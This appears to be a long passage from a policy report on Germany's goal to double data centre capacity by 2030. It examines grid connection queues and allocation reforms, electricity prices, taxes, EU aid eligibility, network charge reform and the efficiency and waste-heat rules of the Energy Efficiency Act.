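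The gap in AI capacity is probably wider than the totals suggest, but no comparable national figures exist. Bitkom noted in 2025 that Meta planned to have 1.3 million GPUs by the end of that year, more than 50 times as many as the JUPITER system in Jülich. Fox and colleagues calculated that an AI gigafactory, the largest data centre then planned for Germany, would be at most one-fiftieth the size of the largest clusters announced worldwide.

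At the government's digital summit in November 2026, Chancellor Merz repeated the goal of quadrupling AI capacity. According to Frischholz, 68% of the experts Bitkom surveyed for its 2026 study expected Germany mainly to train smaller AI models, and 46% considered AI for industry especially important. The experts did not expect the added capacity to make Germany a developer of the most advanced models.

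## Getting a connection to the electricity grid

To double its IT load by 2030, Germany has to add 2,980 megawatts. At the 2025 average PUE of 1.43, the new data centres would need about 4,260 megawatts of connection capacity. Even at a PUE of 1.2, they would need almost 3,600. Developers of large batteries alone have applied to the transmission operators for far more, over 250 gigawatts. Until spring 2026, the operators generally processed applications in the order they received them.

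### From application to power

A grid connection is the right to draw up to an agreed amount of power at one point of the network. The size of the site largely determines the voltage, and the voltage determines which company the developer deals with. Carrying 100 megawatts takes a current of nearly 2,900 amperes at 20 kilovolts, a common medium voltage, but only about 525 amperes at 110 kilovolts. Large sites therefore need the higher voltage to keep cables and losses manageable.

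The German government notes in its strategy that data centres often connect at high voltage, which in Germany usually means 110 kilovolts. Some very large projects connect at the transformers that link this network to the extra-high-voltage lines of 220 or 380 kilovolts. Distribution grid operators run most of the network up to 110 kilovolts, and four transmission operators (50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT and TransnetBW) run the extra-high-voltage network.

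Details differ from one operator to another, but a large connection usually takes six steps:

1. The developer works out the peak demand of the finished site and applies for that capacity. A site with 70 megawatts of IT load and a PUE of 1.43 needs about 100 megawatts.
2. The grid operator calculates whether its lines and transformers could carry the extra load, even if one of them failed. It also has to allow for capacity it has promised to others who are not using it yet.
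3. If there is room, the operator offers a connection point. On the transmission network this is usually a free switch bay in a substation, meaning the switches and measuring equipment that join one customer's line to the station.
4. The operator reserves the capacity, and the two sides sign a contract on the maximum power, the date, the costs and the technical conditions.
5. The developer builds a substation on its own site and a line to the connection point, while the operator extends its side of the network. If a transformer or a transmission line is missing, this step can take many years.
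6. Both sides test the equipment, and the operator switches on the supply.

German energy law requires grid operators to connect customers on fair and equal terms. An operator may refuse if it can show that a connection is impossible or unreasonable for technical or economic reasons, such as a lack of capacity. This requirement therefore doesn't guarantee a developer a connection by any particular date.

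### Why the queue is full

Large batteries make money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. The power system needs many more of them as wind and solar output grows, but developers have applied for more than planners expect it to use. 50Hertz (2026), the transmission operator for eastern Germany, compared the two in slides from May 2026:

| Large batteries | Gigawatts |
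|---|---|
| Grid development plan for 2037, scenario A | 41 |
| Grid development plan for 2037, scenario C | 94 |
| Connection capacity already reserved, end of 2025 | 54 |
| Capacity requested, end of 2025 | 177 |

By the end of 2025, 54 gigawatts of grid capacity had been reserved for batteries, more than scenario A includes for 2037. That is over twelve times what all the new data centres would need if the government met its target. The comparison is rough, since spare capacity on the North Sea coast is of no use to a data centre in Frankfurt, but it shows that data centres account for a small part of the national demand for grid connections.

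Counts of the requests vary. *Herausforderung Netzanschluss*, a two-page paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, gives the figure of over 250 gigawatts and identifies switch bays as the bottleneck. Grid operators are extending their substations and building new ones, but free bays will remain limited for years. According to the paper, without political action many places might be unable to connect new industrial areas, data centres or gas power stations for the next ten years.

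Many of the applications are speculative. A developer can apply at several substations for a single planned battery and build it wherever an operator agrees first. *Netzanschlüsse als Schlüsselfaktor*, a study for the Bavarian business association vbw, describes numerous requests, some for immature projects, that block the procedures. The old allocation rule encouraged this. Germans call it the *Windhundprinzip*, or greyhound principle, because the fastest applicant wins. Developers had reason to apply before securing land or money, since preparing the project first would have put them further back in the queue.

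For batteries, the rule came from the KraftNAV, a 2007 ordinance on connecting power stations to the grid. It covered large batteries because they feed power into the grid as well as drawing from it. The procedure was designed for about ten cases a year in all of Germany, or two to three for each of the four transmission operators. In 2025 the operators had 681 applications from battery projects, almost 70 times that number.

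Data centres only draw power, so the ordinance never applied to them. It still put them at a disadvantage, because they compete with batteries for the same switch bays. A grid operator that had to process battery applications in order of arrival could not reserve a bay for a data centre or factory that might apply a year later.

### Taking batteries out of the KraftNAV

The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, started an initiative on 26 September 2025 to exempt battery storage from the ordinance. On 13 November, the Bundestag went further and asked the government for a comprehensive amendment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Energy Chronicle's *German Bundestag calls for fundamental reform of grid connection procedure* (2025). The amendment was to digitise the procedure, clear the backlog of requests from batteries, industry and data centres, and help operators deal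 with the shortage of capacity.

The government made only the narrower change at first. In December 2025 it removed batteries of more than 100 megawatts from the KraftNAV, according to *Deutschlands Batteriespeicher-Tsunami*, a paper by Glint Solar, which sells software to solar and battery developers. In the strategy, the government calls the change a first short-term measure to stop applicants from blocking connections that new data centres could use.

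The change let the operators choose another way of ranking batteries, but it did not add capacity. The four operators, who publish joint statements as 4ÜNB, supported the change but warned against expecting too much from it. Even with a new procedure for batteries, they saw no new connection options before 2032 for data centres, industrial projects, gas power stations or hydrogen plants that had not yet applied.

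That date matters more for the government's target than the change to the ordinance. A data centre that needs its own connection to the transmission network and had not applied by late 2025 will probably not count towards the 2030 total. The growth has to come mainly from projects that had already applied or reserved capacity, spare capacity at existing sites, and distribution networks that still have room.

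### Ranking projects by maturity

Within weeks, the transmission operators had drafted a replacement, the *Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschlüsse an das Übertragungsnetz* (2026). They sent it to the Economics Ministry and the Federal Network Agency in January and revised it in February. It took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *From first come to first ready*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The procedure covers batteries, data centres and other large consumers. Power stations stay under the KraftNAV, and renewable plants under their own law.

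Under the new procedure, operators compare applications and favour the projects that are closest to being built. A chart by the law firm Gleiss Lutz shows the criteria in the February version, in four groups that each count for 25%:

| Group | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Control of the site, from a preliminary contract up to a lease or ownership; a plan for obtaining permits and contact with the authorities |
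| Technical concept | A project plan, the design of the electrical equipment, and a detailed and legally secured route for the connecting line |
| The applicant | The ability to carry out the project |
| Benefit to the grid and power system | Two or three technologies at the same connection |

Suppose a battery developer applied for a switch bay in 2024 with only a rough idea of the site, and a data centre developer applies in 2026 with a lease, a finished design and a secured cable route. Under the old rule, the battery developer would get the bay because it applied first. If both now apply under the new procedure, the data centre developer will rank higher.

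Some of the criteria are less favourable to data centres, however. The fourth group has no minimum requirement, but it awards points for sharing a grid connection with another technology, and a data centre that does not share gets none of these. A project with no points in this group can reach at most 75% of the total. Data centres may also find it harder to secure land. They usually need a suitable municipal zoning plan, whereas batteries outside built-up areas now have privileged status in planning law, according to Glint Solar. A well-prepared battery project could therefore still rank above a data centre that is waiting for a zoning plan.

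Existing customers can sometimes avoid the ranking. According to 4ÜNB's *Reifegradverfahren FAQ*, grid operators can handle an application outside the procedure if a customer only wants to change the agreed capacity of its existing connection. The customer must not fundamentally change how it uses the grid, the change must require no construction, and the network must be able to carry the load. This helps a data centre that already has a strong connection and an empty hall, but not one applying for its first connection.

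BVES (2026), the energy storage association, welcomed the attempt to create an orderly, transparent and legally secure procedure. It noted that the operators had revised the procedure in response to some of the industry's criticism. It also pointed to the need for up to 94 gigawatts of large batteries by 2037, the high cost of managing an overloaded grid and the amount of renewable power that operators have to curtail.

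Ranking applications by maturity can remove weak ones from the queue, but it is no guide to how many batteries, factories or data centres the country should connect. If enough good battery projects apply, they can still take most of the bays. The debate in 2026 therefore turned to whether the law should reserve capacity for particular kinds of user.

### The government's grid connection bill

Since January 2026, the Economics Ministry had been working on the allocation rules promised in the strategy, as part of a wider bill, the *Netzanschlusspaket* (grid connection package). *Das Netzanschlusspaket* (2026), a paper setting out the ministry's case, argues that existing law gives no effective incentive to coordinate building new plants with expanding the grid.

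The government wants to give transmission operators more freedom to hold capacity for data centres. Its bill would let them reserve connections for individual applicants or whole technologies, according to a set of criteria. The operators' reply to the draft, 4ÜNB (2026), called this sensible and said the proposals as a whole went in the right direction, but added that choosing between batteries, industry, data centres and hydrogen plants raises questions of economic policy. Operators can measure a project's progress, but they have no obvious technical basis for deciding whether a data centre is worth more to the country than a steelworks.

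The distribution networks have different problems. The government's strategy calls for better and more digital procedures there, as well as more information about spare capacity and reliable expansion plans. If developers could look up where capacity exists, they would not need to apply just to find out, and operators could concentrate on serious projects. The government also wants developers to lose reserved capacity if their projects do not progress. Because conditions vary widely between regions, it plans a set of tools instead of one national mechanism.

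The cabinet adopted the bill on 29 July 2026, together with a reform of the Renewable Energy Act. In its explanatory part, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts zur Synchronisierung des Anlagenzubaus* (Bundesregierung, 2026) names large batteries and data centres as new users that put massive pressure on the grid, in addition to electric heating, electric transport and renewables. Bitkom (2026) said the same day that the package was heading in the right direction but had serious design flaws, and demanded priority for data centres and mobile phone masts as critical infrastructure.

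Most of the political argument has been about renewable energy. On 2 October, the Bundestag reported the Bundesrat's objection that the bill contained no real measures to speed up grid expansion (*Bundesrat übt Kritik am Netzpaket*, 2026). At a committee hearing five days later, experts attacked a clause linked to redispatch, the practice of ordering plants to change their output when lines are overloaded (Jeglinski, *Experten üben heftige Kritik am Redispatch-Vorbehalt*, 2026). Both disputes delayed the bill that data centre developers were waiting for, though neither is mainly about data centres.

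The coalition parties' parliamentary groups reached an agreement on 30 November covering the grid connection bill, the renewables reform, the Energy Efficiency Act and other laws. *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (taz, 2026) noted that the letter announcing the agreement gave no date for a vote. *Energiepaket* (Wiedemann, 2026) reported that the Economics Ministry tried until the last moment to talk CDU and CSU members out of the changes to its bills, but failed. More than 100 CDU and CSU members discussed the agreement online on the evening of 1 December. Lease payments and bioenergy were among the points still open on 3 December.

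According to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026), the talks were still under way on 4 December. The coalition has to settle the renewables reform before the end of the year so that the European Commission can approve the subsidies and new plants do not lose support in early 2027. The parties want to pass both laws together, so the deadline also puts pressure on the grid connection bill. For now, the maturity procedure applies to the transmission network without the more specific legal basis that the bill would provide.

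### Starting with part of the power

A developer who cannot get the full capacity may be able to start with less. Under a flexible connection agreement, the grid operator connects the site early and may limit how much power it draws, permanently or at certain times. The Bundestag created the legal framework in 2025 but left much of the agreement's content to the developer and the grid operator.

Take a planned site that needs 100 megawatts in a place where the grid can currently supply 40. Without a flexible agreement, the developer might have to wait until the grid could carry the full load. With one, the site could grow in stages, for example:

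| Stage | Power from the grid | IT load at a PUE of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection at once | 40 MW | 28 MW |
| After the operator adds a transformer | 70 MW | 49 MW |
| After the operator reinforces the line | 100 MW | 70 MW |

A grid connection supplied in stages suits a data centre built hall by hall. Customers rarely fill a large site on the first day, and even established data centres use on average less than 60% of the electricity they would need at full load. A new 100-megawatt site may therefore manage with 40 megawatts for some time. The risk is that the grid operator finishes the extension late, leaving the developer with halls that cannot earn money.

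The agreement could also set a variable limit. The same site might draw 100 megawatts for most of the year, but only 40 during 300 hours in which the local grid is under strain. If it otherwise ran at full power, the limit would reduce its annual use by 18,000 megawatt-hours, or about 2% of the 876,000 it could use without the limit. The site would have to be able to cut its demand by more than half when the grid operator required it.

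A company training an AI model may accept this, because it can save the model's state and resume training later, or move the work to another site, although expensive chips then stand idle. A bank's payment system or a hospital's records must stay available. Colocation companies cannot pause their customers' machines and usually promise them an uninterrupted supply.

A site that must run without interruption can therefore rely only on the guaranteed 40 megawatts, which supports 28 megawatts of IT load. Whenever the limit applies, it would have to cover the other 60 megawatts from its own sources. Doing so for four hours would require a battery that stores 240 megawatt-hours, and a longer restriction would require generators or a larger battery. A flexible agreement therefore mainly helps such a site open in stages.

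These agreements also affect how the government's target should be interpreted. If the example site is still limited to 40 megawatts in 2030, it can support a constant IT load of only 28 megawatts, even if the finished halls are designed for 70. Its capacity would be two and a half times as high if measured by the equipment in the building.

For every site, the two sides have to negotiate when the limit applies, how much warning the grid operator gives, who pays for the control equipment and what happens if the grid extension is late. This takes time. In the strategy, the government promises to work for model contracts as an industry standard. These could make agreements quicker and easier to finance, but would not oblige a grid operator to offer one.

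### Technical rules for large loads

Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand. Small changes in demand from millions of ordinary consumers largely cancel out, but a large data centre is a single load as big as a town's, and its demand can change very quickly. The government notes in its strategy that this applies mainly to commercial data centres, not scientific ones.

AI training is one reason for these changes. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall together within seconds. Repeated swings of many megawatts can disturb the voltage for nearby customers.

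Sudden disconnection is the more serious risk. A short circuit on a transmission line causes a brief drop in voltage over a wide area. Data centres protect their computers from such drops by switching to batteries within a fraction of a second. If many do so at once, the grid has too much power, and voltage and frequency rise. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected in this way after a fault on a single line. The Frankfurt region has more than 1,100 megawatts of IT load, and one fault there could affect much of it.

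Technical rules can reduce these risks by requiring data centres to stay connected through short voltage drops, limit how fast their demand changes, and return to the grid in steps after a disturbance. Grid operators also need accurate data on how a site behaves so they can simulate faults before connecting it.

The government has asked grid operators to develop requirements for data centres, and it wants these included in the national connection rules and the EU's network codes. With common rules, developers would not need a different design for each operator. The EU codes matter because the continental European grid works as one system, so a large disturbance in Germany also affects other countries. Stricter rules may raise the cost of each site, but they could also allow operators to connect more data centres close together without endangering the supply.

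### Who else wants the capacity

As well as batteries, data centres compete for grid connections with companies switching production from fossil fuels to electricity and with large heat pumps that supply district heating networks, according to the government's strategy. vbw adds haulage companies, whose depots need powerful connections to charge electric lorries. If the connection is late, a haulage company may have to cancel its order for the lorries or leave them unused. vbw also warns that delays threaten investment and industry's core business.

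Each group can make a reasonable case for priority. Bitkom argues that data centres should have it because other services depend on them around the clock. BVES argues that storage relieves the grid that everyone else uses. The case for factories and heat pumps is that they have little choice of location, since the factory is already built and a heat pump has to be near the heating network it supplies. A data centre for AI training can be built in many places, but one that serves Frankfurt's banks has to be fairly close to them.

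This makes a general priority for data centres hard to justify. Reserving capacity only where the location matters, or only for sites that accept flexible limits, would take less from other users. The bill's option to reserve connections for whole technologies could be used for either approach, depending on the criteria and how grid operators apply them.

### Frankfurt and the 2030 deadline

Like London and Amsterdam, Frankfurt has little grid capacity left for new data centres. A large site in Frankfurt would normally connect to the local 110-kilovolt network. It is still subject to the queue at the transmission operators, because the local network draws much of its power from the extra-high-voltage lines. The project needs spare capacity in the cables under the city, the local substation and the transformers that feed the substation. According to 50Hertz's slides, the maturity procedure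 also covers large projects on distribution networks and unplanned requests from distribution operators for more capacity. If the Frankfurt network needs a stronger link for a new data centre, its operator may therefore also have to compete with battery and industrial projects for capacity.

The transmission operators' date of 2032 is two years too late for the target. A Frankfurt project that needs new transformers or lines could take even longer, because the local operator has to find space for substations and cable routes in a crowded city. Only projects that already have a firm connection, or that can use spare capacity at an existing site, have a good chance of opening by 2030.

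If data centre capacity in Hesse stayed at its 2025 level of 1,131 megawatts, capacity in the rest of Germany would have to grow 2.6-fold, from about 1,850 to 4,830 megawatts, for the national total to double. Developers would have to complete about 80% of the projects announced outside Hesse on time. This is an extreme case, because some Hessian projects already have grid connections, but it shows how much the national target depends on projects in Hesse.

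Developers may find cheaper land in Brandenburg than in Frankfurt, but there too they need to have secured their power already to open by 2030. Brandenburg lies in 50Hertz's area, and the company warned that the volume of applications and promised connections left newcomers no chance of a transmission connection for the foreseeable future.

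## Electricity supply and price

A data centre's grid connection limits how much power it can draw at any moment. Its electricity bill and emissions depend mostly on how much energy it uses over a year, which is usually well below what the connection would allow.

### From megawatts to terawatt-hours

A data centre's yearly consumption is its IT load multiplied by its PUE, the 8,760 hours in a year and its average utilisation. For all German data centres in 2025, this gives:

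2,980 MW × 1.43 × 8,760 hours × 57% ≈ 21.3 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The 57% is calculated from Bitkom's estimate of consumption, not measured. The government's rounded figure of 21 TWh would make it 56%. The percentage reflects both halls that do not yet have customers and servers running at low load.

If Germany doubles its IT load to 5,960 megawatts by 2030, consumption will depend on the other two factors:

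| Assumption for 2030 | PUE | Utilisation | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes except the IT load | 1.43 | 57% | 43 TWh |
| New sites reach a PUE of 1.2, old ones stay at 1.43 | 1.32 | 57% | 39 TWh |
| As above, but AI computers run closer to full load | 1.32 | 70% | 48 TWh |

Under the plan, data centres would use the equivalent of 7% to 9% of Germany's present electricity consumption, up from 4% in 2025. In this calculation, better cooling saves about 3 TWh, while heavier use of the computers adds 9 TWh. The same data halls would do more computing with that extra electricity.

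The industry association Bitkom forecast lower consumption, about 30 TWh in 2030, in its September 2025 press release *Entlastung beim Strompreis auch für TK-Netze und Rechenzentren*. At the time, it expected roughly 5 GW of capacity. At the same consumption per megawatt, 6 GW would use about 36 TWh.

Bitkom estimates that German data centres will use about 23 TWh of electricity in 2026, 8% more than in 2025. IT load grew by 11%, so the new capacity is either more efficient or not yet full. The longest-range forecast, from a study by Borderstep and others for the Economics Ministry, is about 80 TWh in 2045. Burtscher's *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* reports this forecast and calculates that 80 TWh would power heat pumps in 16 million homes or 40 million electric cars. Consumption would have to grow by just under 7% a year from 2025 to reach that level,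 or by a little over 4% a year from 2030 if it had already reached 43 TWh by then.

### Renewable power on paper

Since January 2024, the Energy Efficiency Act has required data centre operators to match 50% of their electricity consumption with renewable power, rising to 100% on 1 January 2027. The government's March strategy cited that date without suggesting a change. Three months later, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), a bill to amend the act, proposed delaying the 100% requirement until 1 January 2030. According to Gleiss Lutz, the delay is meant to reduce administrative work and make the requirement more feasible.

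Burtscher had expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November, but it is now part of the coalition's energy package, which is still waiting for a vote. Unless the amendment takes effect before the end of December, the 100% renewable electricity requirement will apply from 1 January. Breaking it may not cost an operator much, because the bill does not list it among the offences that carry a fine.

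The law requires operators to match their consumption with renewable electricity *bilanziell*, or on paper. An operator's supplier usually does this with guarantees of origin, certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. The supplier buys one certificate for each megawatt-hour the site uses and cancels it so that nobody else can claim the same power.

A data centre can buy renewable electricity certificates, called guarantees of origin, from a Norwegian hydropower plant that has been running for decades. The certified power doesn't have to be generated in the same hour that the data centre uses electricity. On a windless winter night, a Frankfurt site with certificates for all its consumption draws the same mix from the grid as its neighbours, much of it from gas and coal. German wind and solar plants that receive the usual subsidy cannot issue guarantees of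 origin, so many German buyers depend on certificates from abroad.

Buying certificates from old plants does little to get new ones built, so the campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch wants a stricter duty. Its response to the draft bill, *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026), called for data centres to use additional renewable power fed into the German grid. The industry association Bitkom answered in *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) that the existing duty already goes far beyond what the law requires of other sectors. Bitkom wants any further rules to come from the EU and apply to all industries.

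### Long-term purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement can support new plants more directly. A data centre operator agrees to buy the output of a particular wind or solar farm, often for ten years or more, at a price agreed in advance. The farm's developer can borrow against the future income from the contract. The operator gets a predictable price and usually the guarantees of origin.

A data centre and a wind or solar farm can sign a power purchase agreement without a direct cable between them. In a physical agreement, an energy company takes the farm's output, delivers power to the data centre through the public grid and supplies the rest when the farm produces too little. In a financial agreement, both parties trade on the market and settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If they have agreed on €70 per megawatt-hour and the market price is €90, the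 farm pays the data centre €20 per megawatt-hour. If the market price falls to €50, the data centre pays the farm €20.

Wind and solar power are hard to match to a data centre's demand, which is fairly steady, because their output varies with the weather. A site with a 100-megawatt connection and 57% average use needs about 500,000 megawatt-hours a year. In Germany, a megawatt of solar panels yields roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, so matching the site's annual consumption takes about 500 megawatts of panels. At midday in June they produce several times what the site can use, and at night they produce nothing. The operator or its energy supplier has to sell the surplus, often at low prices because other solar farms are selling too, and buy power for the remaining hours. A mix of wind, solar and batteries matches demand more closely but costs more to arrange.

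Long contracts also suit hyperscalers better than colocation companies. A hyperscaler can commit to 15 years of consumption, while a colocation company's customers may have leases that end much sooner. The dialogue that the federal government promised in the strategy is to cover these contracts, but the government did not offer guarantees, which would make the contracts easier for smaller operators to get.

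### Gas where the grid is short

On-site solar panels cannot replace a grid connection, since even a large roof covered in them supplies only a small part of the electricity a big data centre needs. Some companies therefore want to use fossil fuels as well. Gas engines or turbines can run around the clock if the site has a large enough gas connection and an emissions permit.

A site that needs 100 megawatts but can get only 40 from the grid would need 60 megawatts of gas generation to run at full load, plus spare engines to cover repairs. At a steady 57% load, the engines would have to supply only 17 megawatts and would emit about 67,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At full load all year, they would emit almost 240,000 tonnes.

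A developer facing a wait until the 2030s for a grid connection may be better off with expensive gas power than with an empty hall. The climate risk is that a temporary gas plant stays in use. Once the company has paid for the engines, it has less reason to press for a larger grid connection, and it may want to keep them running to recover the cost. The renewable duty does not expressly rule this out, because it covers how operators match their consumption on paper, not what may generate power on the site.

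### What makes up the price

The German government counts electricity as the largest operating cost of a data centre and places German prices, including network charges, in the upper third internationally. It gave no figures in the strategy. The table applies 2025 rates to the example site that uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year:

| Component | Per megawatt-hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, at the average day-ahead exchange price | about €89 | €45 million |
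| Electricity tax, standard rate | €20.50 | €10 million |
| Levies for combined heat and power, offshore grid connections and special network use | about €11 | €6 million |
| Network charges | depends on region, voltage and pattern of use | – |

Large companies buy much of their power months or years ahead, so the exchange price is only a guide to what a particular operator pays. Network charges differ so much between sites that an average would be of little use, and they can determine which of two German locations is cheaper.

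The first row accounts for most of Germany's disadvantage against France and the Nordic countries. In 2025 the day-ahead price averaged about €61 per megawatt-hour in France, with its nuclear power stations, and about €40 in Finland. At French prices, the example site would have saved around €14 million that year. Industrial customers in the United States paid an average of 8 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour including delivery, less than the energy alone cost in Germany.

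Ireland competes with Germany for data centres and has more capacity relative to the size of its economy, although its wholesale power cost more than Germany's. Price matters most for AI training and other work that can be done almost anywhere.

### Relief that everyone gets

The largest relief for data centres, the end of the renewable energy surcharge, also applies to every other electricity user. Until mid-2022, users paid this surcharge on their bills to support renewable plants. It stood at €65 per megawatt-hour in 2021. The federal government has since covered the cost from its budget. At the 2021 rate, the surcharge would add more than €32 million a year to the example site's bill.

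The government also subsidises the transmission grid, with €6.5 billion in 2026. The subsidy lowers grid charges for companies connected directly to the transmission grid and, indirectly, for customers on the distribution networks. Bitkom called it an important first step but said it was of limited help.

In its March 2026 strategy, the government promised to continue both payments. By July it was planning to spend less on the second (Hoenig (2026), *Womit Stromkunden 2027 bei den Netzentgelten rechnen müssen*, dpa). A subsidy is still planned for 2027 to 2029, according to Premiumpresse's *Netzentgelte*. But network charges will rise noticeably in 2027, even in regions that were supposed to get relief because they have many wind and solar plants (*Netzentgelte steigen 2027 auch bei viel Solar und Wind* (2026)). Data centres will therefore face higher network charges in 2027, the first full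 year after the strategy, than when the cabinet adopted it.

### The electricity tax

Data centres pay the full electricity tax of €20.50 per megawatt-hour because they count as a service industry. Manufacturers pay €0.50, the EU minimum for businesses. For the example site, the difference is €10 million a year. The coalition promised in 2025 to cut the tax to the minimum for everyone, but it only made permanent the existing reduction for manufacturing, farming and forestry.

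When the cabinet approved the bill in September 2025, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, argued that excluding data centres contradicted the government's aims for AI, cloud computing and digital sovereignty. He asked the Bundestag to extend the cut to IT and telecommunications, but it did not. Data centres would have to be on a list of endangered industries to receive either of the two kinds of relief that Germany is seeking or using under EU industrial aid rules. A general cut to the minimum rate would not require this, but it would need money from the federal budget.

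### Two lists in Brussels

Power stations that burn coal or gas have to buy emission allowances and include the cost in their prices. If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and an allowance costs €70 a tonne, allowances add €28 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. When that plant sets the market price, everyone who buys on the exchange pays this cost, including a data centre that has renewable certificates for all its power. Electricity price compensation refunds part of it to industries that might otherwise leave the EU.

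Data centres are still not on the European Commission's list of eligible sectors. The coalition agreement committed the government to pushing for them to be added, but in early December there was no public sign that the Commission had agreed.

A separate EU framework allows temporary relief on the electricity price itself, and uses a different list. Koenig (2026), in *Rechtsgutachten zur Beihilfefähigkeit von Rechenzentren*, a legal opinion that Bitkom commissioned, examined why data centres are missing from this one too. A sector must pass three tests at EU level:

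- Its trade intensity, a measure based on imports and exports, is at least 5%.
- Its electricity intensity is at least 5%.
- The two multiplied together come to at least 2%.

A sector with an electricity intensity of 60% and a trade intensity of 4% would pass the third test, at 2.4%, but fail the first. Data centres have this kind of problem because they use a great deal of electricity, but their cross-border business is mostly data, which the formula does not count as trade. Koenig expects their trade intensity to stay below 5% in almost every case.

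He proposes measuring it by computing power and data traffic instead. He argues that if the Commission will not change the method, it could approve the aid directly under the EU treaty, which permits aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade too much. Either way, the Commission would have to use its discretion, and other industries that fail the formula could then ask for the same treatment.

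In November 2026 the EU approved additional electricity price relief for energy-intensive companies in Germany (Dobler, 2026, *EU genehmigt zusätzliche Strompreis-Entlastungen für die Industrie*). As long as data centres are on neither list of eligible industries, such approvals widen the gap between them and the manufacturers that get relief.

### The reform of network charges

Some data centres already receive a large discount on network charges, which the strategy does not mention. Companies that use more than 10,000 megawatt-hours a year and draw power very evenly can agree individual charges with their grid operator. The size of the discount depends on annual consumption divided by the highest load, expressed in hours. At 7,000 hours or more the charge can fall to 20% of the normal rate, and at 8,000 hours or more to 10%.

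If the example site never draws more than 60 megawatts, its 500,000 megawatt-hours equal about 8,300 hours at peak load. It can qualify for the discount even though it uses little more than half of its 100-megawatt connection, because the rule is based on the highest load the site actually reached. If its normal network charges were €10 million a year, the discount could cut them to €1 million. That saving would be almost as large as the tax cut that data centres did not get.

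This discount is now in doubt. The Federal Network Agency is replacing the system of network charges through a procedure called AgNes. A ruling by the European Court of Justice made the reform necessary (*WAR stützt Pläne der Bundesnetzagentur bei Netzentgeltreform* (2026)), and the present rules expire at the end of 2028. The agency has argued since 2024 that rewarding constant consumption no longer suits a power system with so much wind and solar. A company that risks losing its discount if it varies its load has no reason to use less when power is scarce.

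The government wants flexible data centres to get special consideration, which would help a company training AI models. But a colocation site full of banks' servers could lose the old discount without qualifying for a new one.

The agency's draft of summer 2026 attracted attention mainly for other reasons, such as charges for renewable plants that feed power into the grid (*Verbände fordern Nachbesserungen für Netzentgeltreform AgNes* (2026)). Its president, Klaus Müller, said in August that consumers could expect the reform to lower their electricity prices (*Netzagentur erwartet sinkende Netzentgelte für Stromverbraucher* (2026)). In late November the agency was still planning changes to the final decision (*Bundesnetzagentur plant weitere Änderungen in der finalen AgNes-Festlegung* (2026)). A developer planning a site for 2030 therefore cannot yet calculate its grid charges, which are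 one of the main parts of its electricity price.

### Should large users get relief?

Koenig argues for relief because data centres are unusually sensitive to power prices. They need no deliveries of raw materials and depend less than a factory on local suppliers, so investors can take new projects elsewhere. He also argues that modern factories rely on data centres to control their production. If computing moves abroad, industry faces longer delays and greater security risks, and may eventually move too. Helping data centres would therefore help all the industries that use them, with less distortion than helping each industry separately.

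The data centres that could easily move abroad are different from those that German factories depend on. A site that controls machines in a factory has to be fairly close to it and cannot easily move to Finland. A site that trains AI models could move there without stopping any production line. If the government gave electricity price relief to all data centres, it would spend a good deal of money on sites that would have stayed anyway.

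Giving every data centre the manufacturers' tax rate would cost the federal budget up to €460 million a year at the 2026 consumption of 23 TWh, and about €860 million at 43 TWh. Colocation companies generally pass electricity costs on to their customers, so part of the benefit would go to the American hyperscalers that rent their halls. Cheaper electricity would also weaken the incentive to save it. If the relief came through lower network charges instead, other users would have to make up the difference, because the grid would cost the same to run.

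Electricity also makes up a smaller share of total costs than of running costs. At the 2025 rates in the table, 23 TWh would cost about €2.8 billion before network charges, while Bitkom puts investment in German data centres in 2026 at €23.5 billion. The comparison is rough because buildings last for decades and servers for several years. Still, for a site full of expensive AI chips, a year's delay can cost more than a high electricity price.

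Tying relief to a service the power system needs would answer some of these objections. Sites could pay a lower network charge in return for reducing their load when the grid is under strain, which would favour the AI projects most able to go abroad. The Federal Network Agency could introduce this charge through AgNes without waiting for the Commission to change its lists.

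## Efficiency, waste heat and water rules

At the German average PUE of 1.43, about 30% of a data centre's electricity does not reach its computers. Reducing that share lowers the power bill and lets a site run more computers on the same grid connection. With a 100-megawatt connection, a site can run 70 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.43 and 83 megawatts at 1.2. German law has limited PUE since 2023, but the federal government now wants to relax the rules.

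### What the 2023 Act requires

The Bundestag adopted the Energy Efficiency Act in September 2023. BMWK (2023), then the economics ministry, announced it as Germany's first efficiency standards for data centres. The minister, Robert Habeck, said the previous winter had shown that the country had to watch its demand for energy as well as its supply. The Act took effect on 18 November 2023, according to *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Gröger, 2026), a statement by the environmental research group Öko-Institut. Oder (2026) recalled in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that data centres had a whole chapter in the Act but hardly came up in the public debate.

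A data centre that starts operating on or after 1 July 2026 must reach an annual average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of at most 1.2 within two years of opening. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030.

New sites must also reuse part of their energy, usually by supplying heat to buildings. The minimum is 10% for sites that open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. Older sites have no minimum. This share, called the energy reuse factor, is the energy reused divided by all the energy the data centre consumes. For a site that uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, 20% is 100,000 megawatt-hours of heat, enough for about 8,000 homes that need 12 megawatt-hours each.

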